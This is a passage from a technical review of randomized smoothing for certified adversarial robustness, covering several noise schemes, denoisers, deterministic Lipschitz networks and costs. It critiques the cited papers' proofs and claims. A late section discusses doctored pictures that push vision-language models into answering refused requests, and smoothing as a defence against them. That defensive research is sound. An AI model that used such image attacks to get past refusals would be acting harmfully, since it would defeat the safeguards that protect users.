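The bounds for a given vote come from the worst base classifier that could have produced it. Knowing more about the classifier may rule out that worst case, and the certified radius may then be larger with the same noise. Other methods change the smoothing, by splitting or projecting the image, discarding some noisy copies or letting the noise depend on the input.

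### Several noise distributions

For a 99–1 vote under Gaussian noise, the worst classifier has a flat boundary at a distance of 2.33σ. Doubling the noise would lower that classifier's top-class share to 88%. If a second round of sampling at 2σ still gives 98%, the boundary cannot be flat, so the certified radius must exceed 2.33σ. Predictions still use noise of size σ, so the second round does not change their accuracy.

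*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* develops this idea for any number of noise distributions. It uses a generalized Neyman-Pearson lemma to describe the worst classifier that matches all the measured shares. It also proves that for uniform noise in a cube, a finite set of extra distributions brings the certificate as close as desired to the true worst-case vote share. The proof divides the space around the input into small cubes, samples in each separately, and counts a cube towards the top class only if the classifier gives that class almost everywhere in it.

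This amounts to mapping the whole classifier. Even two cubes along each axis would require 2^3072, or about 10^925, noise distributions for a CIFAR-10 picture, and no finite sample can show that a cube contains no other class. Far fewer distributions suffice when the shape of the boundary is known. For example, two are enough to find the angle of a cone with its tip at the input. But nobody knows the shape of a neural network's boundary in advance. The paper gives no working algorithm, and it describes finding the worst classifier that matches several measured shares as a hard optimization problem.

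The paper also argues that certificates from a single noise distribution become arbitrarily poor in high dimensions. Its example uses uniform noise in an ℓ2 ball and a classifier that gives almost every point the same class. The true share of noisy samples given that class stays near 1 after any shift, but the certificate guarantees only the fraction of the original ball that overlaps the shifted one. If the ball's radius is fixed, this overlap tends to zero as d grows because the noise per pixel shrinks. If the standard deviation per pixel is instead fixed at σ, a shift of 2σ leaves an overlap of about 32% in any high dimension, so the certificate is still far too pessimistic but does not get worse with d.

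To test whether this matters for real networks, the paper slightly enlarged the noise ball around CIFAR-10 pictures. The top class's share of the ball rose for nearly half of the correctly classified pictures, which the paper takes as proof that their certificates could be improved. The supporting proof has a gap because it considers only a worst-case classifier whose region for the top class lies inside the original ball. Points outside both that ball and the ball around the perturbed input do not affect the certificate, so a classifier can match the certificate and still have a rising share. If the true shares barely changed, sampling error would also make about half of them appear to rise.

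### Double sampling

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* uses one extra noise distribution. With two classes, one is enough in principle. If the extra noise covers exactly the region where the classifier outputs the top class, then the top class's measured shares under the two distributions determine the classifier almost everywhere. Choosing that noise requires already knowing the region, so the practical method uses a ball around the input instead.

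The main theorem assumes that the base classifier is right at almost every point within distance T of the input, where T is a length that Gaussian noise stays below with a fixed probability. In high dimensions, T is close to σ√d. The smoothing noise has density proportional to

$$\|z\|_2^{-2k}\exp\left(-\frac{\|z\|_2^2}{2\sigma'^2}\right), \qquad \sigma'^2=\frac{d}{d-2k}\,\sigma^2$$

with d − 2k between 0 and 30. Its mean square per pixel is σ², as for Gaussian noise, but its length varies much more. With d − 2k = 30, nine draws in ten have lengths between 0.79 and 1.21 times σ√d. For Gaussian noise on an ImageNet picture, the same range is within 0.3% of σ√d.

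By the theorem, the certified ℓ2 radius is at least 0.02σ√d for large enough d. A short argument gives a better constant. After a shift of length t, the top class still gets at least the fraction of noisy copies that land in the ball of radius T. In high dimensions the shift is nearly perpendicular to the noise, so it raises the squared length from ‖z‖² to about ‖z‖² + t². For d − 2k = 30, the median of ‖z‖² is about 2.2% below dσ², so more than half the copies stay in the ball as long as t is below about 0.15σ√d. With Gaussian noise, the lengths vary so little that the same argument gives a radius only of order d^(1/4).

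*Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) derives a rate of d^(1/η) for another noise family with a shape parameter η. The paper shows that this rate is essentially equivalent to √d, although it looks faster when η is below 2.

These rates are proved, but the assumption behind them is almost as strong as the conclusion. An adversarial example for a neural network normally has a small neighbourhood of points that the network gives the same wrong answer, and any such neighbourhood has positive volume. The assumption therefore rules out ordinary adversarial examples for the unsmoothed classifier up to a distance of about σ√d, far beyond the radius the theorem certifies.

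The assumption cannot hold for most pictures at common noise levels. With σ = 0.25, the ball around an ImageNet picture has a radius T of about 97. A typical picture's pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.23, which puts it only about 89 from a uniform picture in the dataset's average colour. The balls around two typical pictures with different labels therefore overlap near that uniform picture, and the classifier would have to give both labels there. The paper reports that a well-trained ImageNet classifier may satisfy the assumption for a significant portion of inputs, but random samples from such a ball almost never land near its centre or near the uniform picture.

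The certificate uses the measured share under the second distribution, so it does not need the assumption. But the number of samples then limits the radius. If 100,000 copies from each distribution all get the same class, those votes are still consistent, in any high dimension, with a flat boundary about 4σ to 6σ from the input, depending on k, and no valid certificate can reach past that boundary. The theorem's 0.02σ√d is 1.1σ for CIFAR-10, which is less than the 2.33σ that ordinary smoothing certifies for a 99–1 vote. For ImageNet it is 7.8σ, which 100,000 samples cannot establish. For a fixed d − 2k, the number of samples needed for a radius proportional to √d grows exponentially in √d.

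With 100,000 samples, double sampling certified consistently larger radii than existing methods on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST. With 200,000 to 800,000 samples, the radii also rose, consistent with the theory. Earlier methods had used the slope of the vote share as their extra information, but the paper describes their improvement as marginal and requiring many samples.

### Splitting the image

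Xia and colleagues restrict the base classifier. They divide each two-by-two block of pixels along its diagonals to make two smaller images, add noise to each, and have a separate classifier vote on each one. The class with the largest total share wins. If the top class gets shares p and p′ in the two votes, the certified radius is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\Phi^{-1}(p')\right)$$

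When both votes are 99–1, R is 3.29σ, compared with 2.33σ for ordinary smoothing. The smallest change that overturns the result moves each half by 2.33σ, for a total distance of √2 × 2.33σ.

The proof of this √2 gain assumes equal votes, but a classifier that uses the whole image should get a better vote. Suppose each half has a flat boundary 2.33σ away. A flat boundary that combines the evidence from both halves is 3.29σ away, so ordinary smoothing gives a 99.95% vote and the same radius as splitting. Splitting therefore helps only if the two classifiers lose less by using half the pixels each than they would gain by combining the evidence.

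In the experiments, the split version certified higher accuracy than ordinary smoothing, mostly at small radii. The table shows certified accuracy for classifiers trained on noisy images. At each radius, it gives the better result from σ = 0.25 or 0.50 for ordinary smoothing and from σ = 0.18 or 0.36 for the split version.

| ℓ2 radius | CIFAR-10, whole | CIFAR-10, split | ImageNet, whole | ImageNet, split |
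|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.2% | 83.4% | 67.0% | 70.6% |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 50.2% | 48.4% | 52.0% |
| 1.0 | 22.2% | 24.7% | 38.0% | 38.4% |
| 1.5 | 9.9% | 10.5% | 28.4% | 25.4% |

The ImageNet results come from 500 pictures, so the gain at radius 0.5 amounts to 18 pictures. At the same σ, splitting raised the average certified radius on ImageNet by 29% for σ = 0.25 and by 15% for σ = 0.50, less than the 41% that equal votes would give. Xia and colleagues also list 0% for ordinary smoothing at a radius of 2, only because 100,000 copies are too few to certify that radius at σ = 0.50, the largest value in the comparison.

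Below a radius of 2, the largest reported gains are 12.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11.0 on ImageNet, both at a radius of 0.75. They come from a version that denoises the images with a diffusion model, and the certificates behind them are not valid. To improve the denoising, Xia and colleagues first recombined the two noisy halves, so each classifier's input depends on both halves. The proof requires each classifier's vote to depend on only one half. If both classifiers can respond to the full change, an attacker may need to move the image by only σΦ⁻¹(p), and the reported radius can be too large by a factor of √2.

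Xia and colleagues leave the case of more than two parts unsolved, because finding the cheapest attack is then no longer a convex problem. A cruder bound avoids it. Under Gaussian noise, a vote share can change by at most 0.4/σ per unit of distance. If the top class has an average share of p̄ over k parts, an attacker must lower the total by at least k(p̄ − ½), so the certified radius is at least

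$$2.5\,\left(\bar p-\tfrac12\right)\sqrt{k}\;\sigma$$

If the parts have a fixed size, their number k grows in proportion to d, and for a fixed average share the radius grows as √d. For example, an ImageNet picture can be split into 49 interleaved pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, which increases the radius by a factor of √49 = 7. But Cohen and colleagues get the same factor by averaging blocks of pixels and raising σ, and both methods depend on the redundancy between neighbouring pixels.

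### Projecting onto a subspace

*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) projects the image onto a low-dimensional linear subspace and applies smoothing there. Changes perpendicular to the subspace don't affect the answer, so the certified region extends without limit in those directions. The paper proves a lower bound on the region's volume. It also shows that ordinary classifiers can be attacked through features that contribute nothing to their accuracy, and that projection provably blocks these attacks.

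On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the certified volumes were an order of magnitude larger than those of earlier smoothing methods. But volume is very sensitive to radius in high dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, increasing a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by about 2 × 10^13.

Projection does not change the relation between the vote and the radius. Projecting and then adding Gaussian noise within the subspace gives the same distribution as adding noise to the whole image and then projecting. The method is therefore ordinary smoothing with a base classifier known to ignore directions outside the subspace, and a change within the subspace is still certified only up to σΦ⁻¹(p₁). The ℓ∞ radius does not improve if the subspace contains the uniform images, because raising every pixel by r is then a change of ℓ2 length r√d that the projection leaves intact.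 The certified ℓ∞ radius is still the ℓ2 radius divided by √d.

In *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023) single out double sampling and dimension reduction as the two responses to the dimension problem. They note that reducing the dimension can also reduce computation, while double sampling increases it.

### Using only part of the space

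Valid images have pixel values between 0 and 1, so a certificate need not cover inputs outside this range. This helps little against ℓ∞ changes, because an attacker can still move every pixel towards the middle of its range by any r up to ½, which gives a change of Euclidean length r√d. Limiting the inputs to realistic photographs would exclude many more changes, but attackers can submit unrealistic images.

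*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* instead discards the noisy copies that fall outside a fixed set and counts votes only among the rest. If the set is convex, the formula of Cohen and colleagues holds for the remaining votes without correction. For other sets, the paper proves that these votes alone cannot guarantee any radius, however large the majority.

Drawing each noisy pixel from a normal distribution truncated at 0 and 1 preserves the usual certificate, because the cube of valid images is convex. The noisy copies are then valid images, but they don't necessarily carry more information about the original. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on ImageNet with a 99–1 vote requires a σ of 5.2. At that σ, each noisy pixel is almost uniform between 0 and 1, and its mean rises by only about 0.003 when the true pixel goes from black to white.

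Two certificates are valid for sets that are not convex. One uses each class's share of all the copies, including the discarded ones. The other requires a proof that the retained noise does not vary too much in any direction, which limits its Rényi divergence. The paper tested both with a filter that keeps copies in two parallel bands, using 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set for the CIFAR-10 classes.

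| Method | Correct and certified at ℓ2 radius 0.2 | At radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, shares of all copies | 725 | 0 |
| Filtered, Rényi certificate | 892 | 381 |
| No filter | 948 | 529 |

The better certificate recovers much of what the filter costs, but ordinary smoothing without a filter still certifies more pictures.

### Noise that depends on the input

Most smoothing methods use the same σ for every image, although an image far from any decision boundary could tolerate more noise and one close to a boundary needs less. Varying σ could give each image a more suitable noise level, but it cannot improve on the rates in the Rényi bound or the theorem of Yang and colleagues, because both already cover noise that varies with the input.

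Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, show that σ can hardly vary at all in high dimensions. Suppose that x gets Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and x′, at distance r, gets σ′. The Rényi divergence is

$$D_\alpha\big(N(x',\sigma'^2I)\,\|\,N(x,\sigma^2I)\big)=\frac{\alpha r^2}{2s^2}+\frac{d}{1-\alpha}\log\frac{s}{\sigma'^{\,1-\alpha}\,\sigma^{\alpha}}, \qquad s^2=(1-\alpha)\sigma'^2+\alpha\sigma^2$$

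The second term does not vanish when r = 0, and is about αd·log²(σ′/σ) when the two noise levels are close. It is proportional to d because every pixel gives some evidence about which σ produced the noise, and a classifier can combine the evidence from all d pixels.

For example, let σ′ be 5% smaller than σ. As α approaches 1, the second term is 7.8 for a CIFAR-10 image and 383 for an ImageNet image. A divergence of only 1.6 at that order is enough to turn a 99–1 vote into a tie. With σ′ only 1% smaller, the term is still 15 for ImageNet, so the Rényi argument at that order certifies nothing.

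The D_MR budget is even stricter. If σ′ is larger than σ, the divergence is infinite at every order from σ′²/(σ′² − σ²) upwards. Gaussian noise of this kind can therefore meet a D_MR budget only if σ is constant throughout the ball.

Súkeník and colleagues prove a similar limit for the sharper Neyman-Pearson certificate. When σ and σ′ differ, the worst classifier's boundary is a sphere instead of a plane. The table gives the smallest ratio σ′/σ at which any certificate is possible, even for an arbitrarily small change to the image. The ImageNet row assumes 256 × 256 pixel images.

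| Top class's share | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

For a given σ and vote at x, their certified radius is never larger than the one for constant noise. Any benefit must therefore come from choosing a better σ at x. Several earlier methods chose the best σ for each test image and then used the formula for constant noise. Súkeník and colleagues point out that this is invalid, because the attacker's altered image would get its own σ. One fix keeps σ constant in a region around each certified image, but the classifier then depends on the order in which images arrive.

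Their own method adds more noise to images farther from their 20 nearest training images, but lets log σ change by at most 0.01 or 0.02 per unit of distance. At the lower rate, an image 5 units farther away gets only 5% more noise. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the method certified more images than constant noise did when σ was 0.12 or 0.25, but generally fewer when σ was 0.50. The varying noise was also slightly stronger on average, which may explain part of the gain. Accuracy on unaltered images did not change significantly, and numerical problems prevented a test on ImageNet.

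### Adding the noise in steps

A model can adapt to the input without these problems if it receives the input only through noise. It uses a first noisy copy of the image to select a part to process next, then receives that part with fresh noise. The selection is post-processing of the first copy, so it adds no divergence of its own, and the divergences of the two noisy copies add up. Adaptive Randomized Smoothing, a 2024 method by Lyu and colleagues that *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* cites, certifies multi-step computations.

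Suppose the input can change by up to r in ℓ∞ norm, and each of two looks uses half of a D_MR budget ε. The first look covers all d coordinates and needs noise with standard deviation σ₁ = r√(d/ε). The second covers only a patch of d′ coordinates and needs σ₂ = r√(d′/ε), which is a quarter of σ₁ if the patch fills a sixteenth of the picture. Averaging the two looks with the best weights then makes the noise in the patch about 2.9 times smaller than if a single look had used the whole budget, but the noise outside the patch is about 1.4 times as large.

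The lower bounds still hold for the whole image, because the method only moves noise away from the pixels that matter. The benefit also depends on finding the right patch in the first look, which becomes harder as σ₁ grows with √d. For an ImageNet image with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and ε = 1.82, σ₁ is 9.0 and σ₂ is 2.3, which is still more than twice the full range of a pixel.

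## What the noise costs in measured accuracy

The lower bounds limit how well anyone can recover an image from a noisy copy, but a classifier needs only the label. Certified accuracy has risen substantially since 2019 with the same Gaussian noise and radius formula, so the classifiers caused much of the early accuracy loss. For large ℓ∞ changes, the noise itself is still the main limit on accuracy.

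### Accuracy at each noise level

Cohen and colleagues trained a separate network for each σ, on images with that much noise. The table lists their results next to the expected largest coordinate of the noise, the score Zheng and colleagues used. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and accuracy at radius 0 is ordinary accuracy on unperturbed images.

| Dataset | σ | Expected largest noise coordinate | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
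|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 77% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 66% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 3.7 | 47% | 34% | 22% | 14% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 1.2 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 2.3 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 4.6 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% |

The zeros result from the number of samples, because 100,000 noisy copies cannot certify a radius above about 3.8σ. At σ = 0.50 that limit is about 1.9, so the paper's summary table must be wrong to list a certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2 for that noise level. The detailed results give the 19% for σ = 1.00, where accuracy on unperturbed images is 44%, not the 57% in the summary.

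Within each dataset, more noise means lower accuracy at radius 0, but the score is a poor guide for comparing datasets. The largest noise coordinate is always bigger on ImageNet, yet raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 lowers accuracy by 23 percentage points on ImageNet and 30 on CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. A uniform grey picture also ranks above every noisy image in the table by this score, although no classifier could get a label from it.

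Resolution matters more. At σ = 1.00, averaging each 16-by-16 block of an ImageNet picture leaves a 14-by-14 picture with noise of 0.06 per value, while averaging a CIFAR-10 picture down to 16 by 16 leaves noise of 0.5 per value.

### Removing the noise before classification

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy copies because it wasn't trained on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) therefore put a custom-trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced that denoiser with an off-the-shelf diffusion model and retrained nothing. The method certified 71% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which was 14 percentage points more than the best earlier result by any method and 30 more than denoised smoothing.

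Their denoiser works in a single step, unlike the repeated steps used to stabilize attention maps. Write the noisy image as x + σu, where u is standard normal noise. The diffusion model estimates u as û and subtracts σû, which gives

$$\hat{x} = x + \sigma\,(u-\hat{u})$$

Any error in the estimate is multiplied by σ. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, measured the effect on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images. As σ grew, the denoised images differed more from the originals, both in ℓ2 distance and on a measure of visual similarity.

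To fix this, they train the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes. They draw noise, change it slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error after denoising, and train on the resulting image. The next table compares their ImageNet results with those of Cohen and colleagues, using the best σ at each radius.

| Certified accuracy on ImageNet, by ℓ2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
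|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, no denoiser | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Denoiser, classifier unchanged | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 13% |
| Denoiser, classifier trained on denoised images | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 22% |
| Denoiser, classifier trained on its worst mistakes | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The last three rows come from Hedayatnia and colleagues, who certified only 100 ImageNet images. The 74% therefore has a margin of error of about 9 points either way and is not clearly better than the 71% that Carlini and colleagues reported. The improvement looks larger against Hedayatnia and colleagues' own rerun of the Carlini method, which reached only 62%, or 68% with fine-tuning.

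At σ = 0.50, accuracy on unperturbed images has risen from 57% in 2019 to 79%, a gain much too large to be chance. About half of the 2019 errors at that noise level therefore came from the classifier rather than from information lost to the noise. Doubling σ to 1.00 still reduces the newer accuracy to 68%. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) likewise describes the trade-off as steep even with a denoiser, because smoothing certifies against only small attacks and lowers accuracy on legitimate images.

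On CIFAR-10, the denoiser alone helps little. With an unchanged classifier, it certified 23.0% of pictures at radius 1, compared with 22% for Cohen and colleagues. Training on the denoiser's worst mistakes raised this to 46.6%. At radius 0.25, it was still behind, at 69.6% compared with 74.9% for SmoothAdv, a 2019 method that trains against attacks on the smoothed classifier and has no denoiser. The denoiser may help less on CIFAR-10 because small pictures contain less redundancy.

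### Why the denoiser does not break the bounds

Denoising is post-processing, so it adds no information about the original image and leaves the radius formula unchanged. A single network trained on noisy images could in principle do as well. The denoiser helps because it already encodes what photographs look like, which a classifier would otherwise have to learn from noisy examples.

The denoised image can still be much closer to the original than the noisy image is. This does not conflict with the restored Rényi bound, which applies to the average error over random corners of a cube, not to the error on photographs.

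As a simple model, suppose all photographs lay in a flat subspace with k = 1,000 dimensions. Projecting the noisy image onto the subspace would remove all the noise perpendicular to it. The root-mean-square noise per pixel would fall by a factor of √(d/k), which is about 12 for an ImageNet picture, so σ = 0.50 would leave only 0.04 per pixel. The bound would still apply inside the subspace, so for ℓ2 robustness with radius r and budget ε, the total Euclidean error would be at least of order r√(k/ε), instead of r√(d/ε) for unrestricted images. Real photographs do not form a flat subspace, but denoising them has a similar limit. A denoiser can remove noise that looks unlike any photograph, but it cannot determine which of two plausible photographs the noisy image came from.

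### Certificates that use no noise

A network can also be stable by construction. If the difference between its scores for two classes changes by at most K per unit of ℓ2 distance, a difference of s certifies a radius of s/K. K is a Lipschitz constant, and multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid K for the whole network. That product is usually far too large to be useful unless every layer nearly preserves distances.

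In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built such a network from rotations, image shifts and absolute values, none of which can increase the distance between two inputs. Most earlier networks of this kind were small, but the largest LipNeXt has two billion parameters. It certifies an image in a single pass, with no probability of error.

| ImageNet certificate | Accuracy without attack | Certified at ℓ2 radius 0.14 | Certified at ℓ2 radius 1 |
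|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, trained for radius 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |
| LipNeXt, trained for radius 1 | 41.0% | – | 22.4% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.50 | 57% | – | 37% |
| Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues, σ = 0.50 | 79% | – | 64% |

At radius 1, the deterministic network still scores below the smoothing results of 2019. At radius 0.14, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reports 56.1% for smoothing with 2,000 noisy copies per image. The comparison is closer on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt, trained with extra images from a diffusion model, reached 92.7% without attack, 81.7% at radius 0.14 and 55.8% at radius 0.42. SmoothAdv certified a higher share, 63.4%, at the larger radius of 0.5, but its accuracy without attack was lower, at 80.1%.

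The noise bounds do not apply to LipNeXt, and the Lipschitz condition need not reduce accuracy in principle. For any classifier, moving an image changes its distance to the nearest decision boundary by no more than the distance moved. A network that computed this distance to the boundary would certify the exact radius. LipNeXt falls short because such functions are hard to learn with layers that preserve distances. Larger versions do better. On 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

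### The ℓ∞ norm at 2/255 and 8/255

For a CIFAR-10 picture, dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d = 55 gives the ℓ∞ radius it covers. The 62.8% that Hedayatnia and colleagues certify at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore also holds for ℓ∞ changes of up to 2.3/255. In 2020, Blum and colleagues reached almost the same accuracy, 62.6% at 2/255, while the best method without smoothing in their comparison reached 54.0%. By the same conversion, the deterministic method LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at 1.95/255. At this small radius, smoothing does at least as well as these deterministic methods, despite the factor of √d.

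At 8/255, the certificate requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10. Cohen and colleagues certified only 14% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.5, while random guessing would label 10% correctly. On ImageNet the required radius is 12.2, about four times the largest in the table of denoiser results.

Interval bound propagation works directly in the ℓ∞ norm, so it needs no such conversion. If every pixel can move by up to r, a first-layer neuron with weights w can move by up to r times the sum of the |w_i|. The method passes these ranges through the network layer by layer and checks whether the answer can change. The ranges can still grow with the dimension, depending on the weights. For example, a neuron that spreads weights of total Euclidean length 1 evenly over d pixels has a range of r√d on either side. Training must therefore steer the network away from such neurons, whereas the noise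 in smoothing has to protect against every base classifier, including one that adds up all the pixels.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that propagating bounds requires special training, supports only some architectures, and takes too much time and memory for complex models or high-dimensional data.

### Classes that smoothing can erase

Average accuracy over all classes can hide large losses in some of them, which Mohapatra and colleagues have called a "hidden cost" of smoothing. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a class disappears under smoothing, though they use it to show that a certificate can be far too conservative.

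Suppose the base classifier assigns a thin slab of the input space to class A and everything on both sides of it to class B. At the centre of the slab, class A wins the vote only if more than half of the noisy samples stay inside, which requires the slab to be at least 1.35σ wide. If it is thinner, the smoothed classifier answers B everywhere, which is perfectly stable but wrong for every member of class A. Smoothing narrows a slab 1.5σ wide by 38%, but one 2σ wide by only 7%.

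The loss of accuracy grows when a class's region is bounded in many directions. If the region is bounded in 100 perpendicular directions instead of one, its width in each must be at least 5.4σ for the class to keep half the votes at the centre. As σ rises, smoothing therefore shrinks compact regions and expands large, open ones. Training on noisy images can widen a compact region, but only by shrinking the regions next to it.

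### The price of the vote

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 picture with 100,000 noisy copies on a single graphics card of the time, and 110 seconds for an ImageNet picture. Predicting a class without a radius takes much less time. With 100 copies and σ = 0.25, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds. The system abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close, and it was right on 65%, compared with 69% for 10,000 copies. An attacker can exploit abstention with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, which cannot alter the true winner but can bring its share so close to one half that the system usually abstains.

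Fewer copies also shorten the radius, because the lower confidence limit on p₁ falls. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, estimate that n copies give a fraction

$$1-\frac{1.64\,z}{\sqrt n}$$

of the average radius that unlimited copies would give, where z is 3.29 for the usual 99.9% confidence. The estimate assumes that the top class nearly always has a share above 0.7. It gives 95% of the full radius for 10,000 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 46% for 100. An average hides what happens to the most stable inputs, however. A unanimous vote of 100 copies can certify only 1.5σ, however stable the classifier really is.

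*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* saves more by weakening the guarantee. It replaces the certificate with a test that needs little computation, such as whether the classifier's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set using clean, unlabelled images so that the chance of approving an answer changed by an attack is at most 5%, averaged over future inputs. Because an attack can raise the error rate, the limit on clean images must be lower than 5%. For changes of size 0.14 and σ = 0.50, one version of the method sets that limit at Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.28), or 2.7%, which an attack could raise to 5%.

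| Method on ImageNet, ℓ2 radius 0.14 | Share of inputs approved | Network passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Cheap test alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Cheap test, then smoothing if it refuses | 72.4% | 829 |

Fifty of the 51 passes choose the label, and one decides whether to approve it. The combined method approves 2.3 points more than smoothing because the one-pass test accepts some inputs that smoothing would have refused. Those extra approvals have no individual guarantee. The 5% limit also does not apply within any single class or group of images, so an attacker who can choose which images to submit may be able to concentrate on the weak classes or groups.

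Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, run the network once on the clean image instead of running it on noisy images. They treat the network as linear near that image, so Gaussian noise on the pixels becomes approximately Gaussian noise on the class scores. They convert this into a distribution over class probabilities, draw samples from it and count how often each class has the highest probability. On small devices such as a Raspberry Pi 4, this is up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing.

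The approximation does save time, but its certificate is doubtful because the confidence limit covers only the error from sampling the approximate distribution, not the error of the approximation itself. At σ = 0.25, the noise on an ImageNet picture has a typical length of 97, and the network's behavior that far away can't be inferred from its slope at the clean image. For example, a network could give one class in a tiny ball around the image and another class everywhere else. The approximation would then predict a nearly unanimous vote for the first class, even though almost all the noisy copies would be assigned to the second.

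The reported results are consistent with this. Lin and colleagues obtain useful radii for networks trained without noise, but show that ordinary smoothing certifies very little for such networks because they classify real noisy copies poorly. Cohen and colleagues' formula already gives the largest radius that the true vote supports, so if fast certificates are much larger than sampling error can explain, the approximation has probably overstated the vote.

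### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model takes a picture and a text prompt and replies in text. Smoothing needs a vote, but two replies are rarely identical, so Seferis and colleagues use a second language model as a judge. The judge can sort replies into harmful and harmless, match them to a robot's fixed list of actions, or group those that mean the same thing.

They tested the harmful-or-harmless version on LLaVA 1.6, with Gemma 2 as the judge. The prompts were requests the model should refuse, such as for instructions for a bank robbery, and came from earlier work in which a doctored picture made a model comply. They added noise with σ = 0.50 to the picture and left the text unchanged. With 100 noisy copies, the average certified radius was about 60% of its value with 1,000 copies, and certified accuracy was about 10% lower. On four A100 graphics cards, up to about 50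 copies took 1.6 seconds, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds, and 1,000 copies took 38 seconds. At least one prompt got no certificate because most of the replies were harmful even without an attack.

The paper's theorem corrects for the judge's errors. If the judge misclassifies a fraction e of replies and reports a harmless share q, the true share is (q − e)/(1 − 2e). Since this is at least q whenever q is above one half, the paper concludes that any judge with an error rate below one half gives a safe radius. But the formula assumes that the judge makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate. If a judge never flags a harmless reply but misses 20% of harmful ones, and only 47% of the replies are harmless, it will pass 57.6% of them. The system will then certify a model that usually complies, because the certificate covers only the judge's verdicts.

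The guarantee holds only for attacks within the certified radius, although Seferis and colleagues describe the experiment as a provable defence against state-of-the-art attacks. A unanimous vote of 100 copies at σ = 0.50 certifies an ℓ2 radius of 0.75. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that radius covers an ℓ∞ change of half a brightness step. The method does not protect against changes to the prompt, and Seferis and colleagues leave the design of suitable noise for text as an open problem.

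### Whether a certificate amounts to security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates, as researchers now present them, may offer "security theater". Their main objection is that a certificate does not show whether an image is genuine. It measures the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, and an image that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate. A certificate may even help an attacker who can see it, by showing where not to search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

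A certificate computed on an altered image can still rule out a successful attack, which weakens the objection about altered images. Suppose an attacker moves an image by at most r, and the system certifies its answer on the altered image out to radius r. The original image then lies inside the certified ball, so it would have received the same answer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* treats this as the normal way to use a certificate, with the system certifying whatever image it receives and abstaining if it cannot. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker whose change stays within the certified radius, measured in the certificate's norm.

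Their stronger point is that an attacker can instead rotate the picture, or make an ℓ∞ change that an ℓ2 certificate barely covers. This problem is worse for large images because, under the noise bounds, just adding more noise cannot extend smoothing to an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on ImageNet. Defenders of certificates can answer that partial protection is better than none, and that, unlike an experimental defence, a proof does not fail when someone invents a better attack of the same size. Cullen and colleagues reply that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other precautions.

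A certified answer can also be wrong without any attack. In the ImageNet results at radius 0.14, smoothing certified 70.1% of images, but only 56.1% were both certified and correctly labelled, so one certified answer in five was wrong. Cullen and colleagues suggest that a missing certificate is the only reliable signal of an attack. Even so, it is weak evidence, because smoothing failed to certify the other 30% of images even at this small radius.
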